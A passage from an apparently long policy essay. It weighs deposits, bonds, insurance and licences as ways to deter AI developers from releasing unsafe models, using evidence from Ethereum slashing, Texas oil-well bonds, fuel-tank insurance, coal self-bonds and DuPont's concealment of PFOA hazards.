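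If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and each life is valued at $10 million, the developer would owe each person $10, or about $80 billion for 8 billion people. At a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would owe $80 trillion, which amounts to a ban.

If the developer pays a charge before release, its decision no longer depends on the probability of forfeiture. The developer in the worked example would repair its model if the repair lowered the charge by more than $2 billion. But to set the charge, someone has to measure the risk before release. Weil, who used to advocate carbon taxes, told AXRP that they work because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage and is easy to measure. Two AI systems of the same size can carry very different risks, so a tax on size would treat careful and careless developers alike. Weil added that if regulators could measure the risk accurately,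 they could simply decide whether to allow the release.

Governments have also struggled to charge according to risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the US terrorism insurance programme charges essentially flat rates. A flat charge on AI models would give developers no reason to repair them.

A regulator that issues licences can stop a release without putting a price on it. Weil would leave part of the decision to insurers by requiring a developer to buy cover for the worst harm its system could do. But an insurer has no reason to expect to pay for human extinction, so it would need some other reason to investigate that risk. Punitive damages for near misses could provide one, but some states, including California, forbid insurance against them.

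Weil prefers liability to detailed safety rules because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, and developers are more likely than Congress to find out. This argument is weaker when a model is known to be unsafe. The developer's own evidence shows that the model exceeds the limit, so the regulator can refuse a licence without knowing how to fix the model.

A ban on all systems above a certain capability level would not require tests of individual models, but Weil thinks it would be extraordinarily difficult to enforce worldwide. Bans and licences both need a penalty for developers that ignore them, and a conduct deposit could provide one. The regulator could take the deposit before any catastrophe, while the courts and the developer still exist. The regulator would also need the power to shut the model down immediately, because taking the deposit after a year would not prevent a catastrophe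 in the first month.

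## Evidence from slashed validators, bonded industries and concealed hazards

No AI developer has lost a deposit for releasing an unsafe model, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Ethereum has confiscated validators' stakes since 2020, and Texas has required oil and gas producers to post bonds since 2002. Two researchers used internal records from DuPont, the chemical company, to compare its profit from a known hazard with the penalties that eventually followed.

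### Ethereum's slashing record

Ethereum had slashed 573 validators by mid-2026, according to the data firm Rated. That is about one for every 2,100 of the 1.2 million validators AMBCrypto reported in September 2025. AMBCrypto put the number slashed by then below 500, so the two counts may not agree exactly.

| Size of operator | Validators slashed since 2020 | Validators slashed in the last two years |
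|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 validators | 243 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 60 | 50 |
| 10 to 100 | 23 | 9 |
| Individuals staking alone | 227 | 62 |

Three operators, Kraken, Bitcoin Suisse and Ankr, account for 257 of the 573.

Most of these validators lost very little. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* puts the usual penalty at around one ether. The validator also earns no rewards for about 36 days and pays about 0.07 ether in fines for missed votes. At one ether each, all the slashings together cost about $1.2 million at the November 2026 price, while the total stake is worth about $91 billion.

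The largest recent slashing incident was an accident, and most earlier cases weren't attacks either. In September 2025 Ethereum slashed 39 validators that used SSV, a system that splits a validator's work among several operators. Cryptonewz (2025) reports that routine maintenance at Ankr triggered one group of slashings. The other group involved validators that had moved from a different provider two months earlier, and investigators believe a second copy of the setup was still signing votes. One validator with 2,020 ether lost about 0.3 ether.

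The penalties seem to have made operators more careful. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) notes that companies that stake for customers have built systems to prevent double-signing and advertise that Ethereum has never slashed them. The largest operators have had only one validator slashed in two years. But an operator with thousands of validators would hardly notice the loss of one ether, so the fear of losing customers may matter more than the penalty.

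### Why the absence of attacks is weak evidence

Nobody has ever finalized two conflicting histories on Ethereum. Slashing may be the reason, but there are other possible explanations. An attacker would need to control a third of the stake, worth about $30 billion, which very few people could assemble. Exchanges can also protect themselves by waiting, and an attacker who held that much ether would lose heavily if its price collapsed.

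The record is also short, since Ethereum has relied on proof-of-stake for only a little over four years. Even if attacks came every 17 months on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

Comparing networks with and without slashing would be more informative. Alston and colleagues, funded by the Ethereum Foundation, surveyed the 100 largest cryptocurrency networks by market value and a few smaller ones with unusual penalties, using technical papers, press reports, and questions to developers on Discord and Telegram. Most staking networks have automatic penalties, but the details vary widely. Cosmos suspends or permanently removes offenders, Polkadot takes more when many validators offend together, and Tezos confiscates deposits from validators that other participants report. Some networks have no automatic penalties, and a few allow appeals.

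Alston and colleagues could not fully explain this variety, because networks document their rules unevenly. The differences may reflect different needs, imitation or chance. They also point out that a network with few penalties may have excellent rules, good luck or poor records.

Solana, one of the largest networks, has never slashed a validator, according to Helius, a Solana service provider. If a validator attacked, the other participants would have to agree to restart the network without the attacker's stake. Nobody has reported a successful double-spending attack on Solana's validators, so automatic slashing can't be the only thing that keeps large networks safe.

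Ethereum's record is much better evidence about attribution and collection. The software has identified hundreds of double-signers and taken their money without a trial, although most of them seem to have made honest mistakes. A validator slashed for an honest mistake loses about $2,000. A similar error rate would be much harder to accept in AI, where a handful of developers might each have billions of dollars on deposit.

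The survey also suggests a limit on how long a regulator should hold a developer's deposit. Alston and colleagues argue that if a stake stays locked for too long, its owner starts to treat it as an entry fee already spent. A deposit that a developer could recover only after many years might therefore be a weaker deterrent.

### Texas oil wells before and after compulsory bonds

Oil and gas producers have to plug their wells when production ends because unplugged wells can leak into groundwater. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 per well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A small producer can avoid the expense by going bankrupt and leaving the state with "orphan" wells.

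In June 2001, Texas passed a law that required every oil producer to post a bond. The law took effect in March 2002, but each company didn't have to comply until it next renewed its annual licence. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose to delay. For a year, some producers had bonds and others didn't, while all faced the same oil prices.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this arrangement to measure the bonds' effects. The results below come from its online appendix.

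| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry | 14.9% in the first year, up from 9.2% the year before |
| The smallest fifth of producers | 28.3%, up from 16.5% |
| The largest fifth of producers | 7.1%, up from 7.0% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down about 5% |
| Orphan wells per lease among producers that left | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | Down 25% |
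| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69% |

The evidence is strongest for output, because Boomhower could compare bonded and unbonded producers in the same month. In the surrounding years, when nothing else changed, licence renewals had no measurable effect on small producers' output.

The environmental results rely more on comparing Texas before and after the law, so something else might have caused part of the improvement. Boomhower checked the state's other rule changes from 2001 and 2002 and found them mainly procedural. The fall in blowouts shrinks to 51% when Louisiana serves as a comparison, which is still large. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) adds that violations fell among small producers but hardly changed among large ones, as one would expect if the small ones had previously counted on bankruptcy.

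The bonds worked partly by driving out bad operators. Insurers priced each bond according to the producer's finances and safety history, and the small producers with the worst records left the market. Other companies took over many of their wells. Among the smallest 60% of producers, 15.6% of leases changed hands during the first year, compared with 9% in the surrounding years.

These effects came from small stakes. Texas producers that bond wells individually now post $2 per foot of depth, while plugging costs about $16 per foot on average, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. An 8,000-foot well therefore needs a $16,000 bond, though plugging it would cost about $128,000. The Texas result supports the earlier argument that a stake much smaller than the harm can still change behaviour.

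But small bonds leave most cleanup costs unpaid. When the oil company Weatherly went bankrupt, it had a $250,000 bond covering more than 100 wells, and the state had to cover most of a $10 million shortfall. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that Weatherly's top executives received $8.6 million in the year before the bankruptcy. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* puts the nationwide cost of plugging and cleaning up wells at $151.3 billion if governments have to do it.

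Producers can also sell old wells to companies with less to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American wells with low revenue are especially likely to go to companies with low revenue. Transferred wells produce similar amounts afterwards but are less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could similarly sell a risky model to a company with few assets, unless the original deposit had to stay in place until the buyer posted its own.

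The Texas study is the best available evidence on the size and collection of a stake, but oil wells and advanced AI are very different markets. Boomhower's data cover more than 8,000 producers, the smallest of which earned less than $27,000 a year. Insurers had long experience with oil well accidents, but they have no such experience with AI. Other producers could take over when one left, whereas only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so forcing out even one would change the market. A well takes years to run dry, but a developer may replace its best model several times a year, and the bond would have to cover each new version.

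### Fuel tanks and promises to restore mines

Pricing insurance by risk can reduce leaks from underground fuel tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examines 14 years of leaks, during which Michigan closed a public fund that had paid for cleanups and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. The change reduced leaks by more than 20%, or about 3,000 over eight years, because insurers gave owners a financial reason to replace or close their riskiest tanks.

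Both systems paid for cleanups, so the study mainly tests whether the owner's cost depends on the hazard. A tank insurer can ask about a tank's age and construction. An insurer of AI models would find it much harder to tell which model was likely to fail, and it might have five customers, while a tank insurer has thousands. One bad judgment could expose it to a far larger loss than a leaking tank would cause.

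Coal mining shows the risk of accepting a guarantee when no third party holds money to back it. American mining companies must guarantee that they will restore the land, but regulators have allowed some financially strong companies to "self-bond", or back the guarantee with only their own promise. Alpha Natural Resources had about $411 million in self-bonds in Wyoming when it filed for bankruptcy in 2015. During the bankruptcy, the state accepted a priority claim of $61 million, about 15% of the total.

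A self-bond fails to secure payment because it loses value when the company does. An AI developer's promise to pay would have the same weakness and could lose its value much faster. A coal company usually weakens over several years as demand falls, which gives a regulator time to ask for better security. An AI disaster could create claims against the developer and destroy its value on the same day.

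### A ruling that protected parent companies

If removing a stake makes companies less careful, that is further evidence that stakes deter. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company isn't liable for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary. Some lower courts had held parents liable more readily, so the ruling gave parents in those parts of the country new protection.

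*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared subsidiaries that the ruling affected with others that it didn't. Toxic emissions rose 5% to 9% at the affected subsidiaries. Increased production doesn't explain the rise, so these subsidiaries appear to have invested less in controlling pollution.

The effect is modest, probably because the subsidiaries still had to obey environmental rules and had their own assets to lose, but it shows that companies respond to the size of the stake when the hazard and the technology stay the same. The many factories in the study can adjust their emissions a little at a time, whereas an AI developer makes a few large decisions about releases. A similar weakening of liability might therefore leave most of those decisions unchanged but lead the developer to release one unsafe model. That release could do more harm than a small rise in emissions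 at many factories.

### What DuPont knew in 1984

DuPont is the closest parallel to a developer that knows its model is unsafe. From 1951 to 2013 it made Teflon using a chemical called PFOA, or C8, which it released into the air, soil and water around a plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the company's reasoning from thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits.

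By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that PFOA doesn't break down and that it builds up in the body. In 1981 the company monitored seven babies whose mothers had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had defects of the eyes and nostrils. It moved women out of the PFOA unit but didn't tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water nearby and found PFOA in it.

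That May, the heads of the business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, continue with an incinerator to reduce emissions, or continue without one. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They chose to continue without the incinerator, and the company then more than doubled production.

The managers may not have seen the danger as clearly as these findings suggest. The memo from the meeting left out important facts and recorded a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales find no clear proof that senior managers consciously decided to harm people. DuPont did not set its limit of one part per billion for PFOA in drinking water until later. The case therefore fits the definition of a known-unsafe model imperfectly in 1984 and better afterwards, when the company found levels above its own limit and continued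 anyway.

### The profit and the expected penalty

Shapira and Zingales convert each cost and benefit into its value in 1984.

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from using PFOA | $1.1 billion |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of nearby residents | At least $369 million |
| Penalties that DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

The profit figure is the midpoint of a range from $760 million to $1.5 billion. Shapira and Zingales derive this range from an estimate by DuPont's managers that replacing PFOA would endanger $100 million to $200 million of profit a year. They assume that this profit would have grown with inflation until 2013, and discount it at 17.1% a year.

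The estimate of harm covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the most exposed water districts. It values each death at $3.6 million and leaves out environmental damage. Even this cautious estimate is about 20 times the cost of the incinerator.

For DuPont's shareholders, however, the incinerator was worth buying only if it was likely enough to save them from the penalties. If $p$ is the chance of getting caught, the condition is

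$$p \times \$100 \text{ million} > \$18.8 \text{ million}$$

so the decision changes at a probability of about 19%. This is the developer's inequality with the cost of the repair as the gain and the delay already included in the penalty. For stopping altogether, there is no such probability. Giving up $1.1 billion to avoid a $100 million penalty would have been a bad bargain for shareholders even if DuPont had been certain to pay.

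The $100 million looks small because DuPont paid so late. The table discounts the payments Shapira and Zingales list at their rate of 9.8%, counting the health study and monitoring as a single payment in 2005.

| Payment | Year | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State fine | 1997 | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Settlement over drinking water | 2005 | $107 million | $15 million |
| Health study and medical monitoring | 2005 | $350 million | $49 million |
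| Federal settlement for withholding information | 2005 | $16.5 million | $2.3 million |
| Settlement of about 3,500 lawsuits | 2017 | $670 million | $31 million |
| Total | | $1,144 million | $97 million |

If DuPont had paid the same $1,144 million five years after the meeting, the payment would have been worth about $717 million in 1984. The incinerator would then have made financial sense at any chance of getting caught above 2.6%.

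The 19% is a rough figure. Half of the penalty comes from the study and monitoring, which the company would have paid for gradually. Without that item, the break-even probability rises to about 39%. The $18.8 million seems to be calculated as if the incinerator would run forever. If its costs ended in 2013, when the use of PFOA ended, they would be worth about $15 million, and the break-even probability would fall to about 15%.

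### How likely DuPont was to be caught

Nobody knows what probability DuPont's managers assigned to being held to account. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been below 19%, because it happened only after four unlikely events. A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies. Employees had written candid emails before they realized that lawyers could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. The lawyers used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for blood tests and interviews, and the resulting study of about 65,000 people established the links to disease.

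If each event had an independent 50% chance, all four would occur together about 6% of the time. This calculation probably understates the chance of detection because it counts only the route that exposed DuPont. Another lawyer, scientist or employee might have exposed it some other way. Candid emails would also have been more likely to surface once a determined lawyer was looking for them.

The response to a government amnesty is better evidence that companies expected to escape penalties by staying silent. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency briefly let chemical companies report risks they had concealed in return for reduced penalties. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

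DuPont also worked to keep its chance of being held liable low. An in-house lawyer taught employees how to avoid leaving written evidence about PFOA. Recipients of a 1994 memo had to return their numbered copies for shredding. When scientists asked for money for further research in 1991, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". After tests found PFOA above the company's limit of one part per billion, it raised the limit to 150. It also switched to an outside laboratory whose raw results were about half as high.

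A larger penalty would have given DuPont more reason to hide the evidence. Shapira and Zingales therefore favour measures that reveal information, such as rewards for whistleblowers.

The managers had little to fear personally. By the time the story came out, those responsible in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. Most board members in 1984 belonged to an incentive plan tied to the company's earnings, and the company had granted its executives stock options, so both groups could benefit from the profits long before the company paid for the harm.

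Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because a respected company with a reputation to protect seemed unlikely to behave this way. This single case shows that such a company can profit from a known hazard, but not how often this happens. DuPont had enough money to pay damages, so it wasn't judgment-proof. Deterrence failed because the harm was unlikely to be attributed to the company and damages took decades to collect.

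AI could be easier to police than chemicals for two reasons. Shapira and Zingales conclude that fear of a damaged reputation deters companies best when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain. PFOA caused diseases slowly, and each victim might have fallen ill anyway, whereas a cyberattack by an AI agent can do visible damage within hours. Regulators also have far fewer AI developers to watch than chemicals, of which about 85,000 are on the market.

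Making the product safer is less attractive financially for an AI developer than it was for DuPont. DuPont could have kept selling Teflon and controlled much of the pollution for less than 2% of the profit. An AI developer that repairs its model can also lose customers to a rival. DuPont also had decades to reconsider and install the incinerator, whereas a developer can't take back a dangerous model's weights after publishing them.
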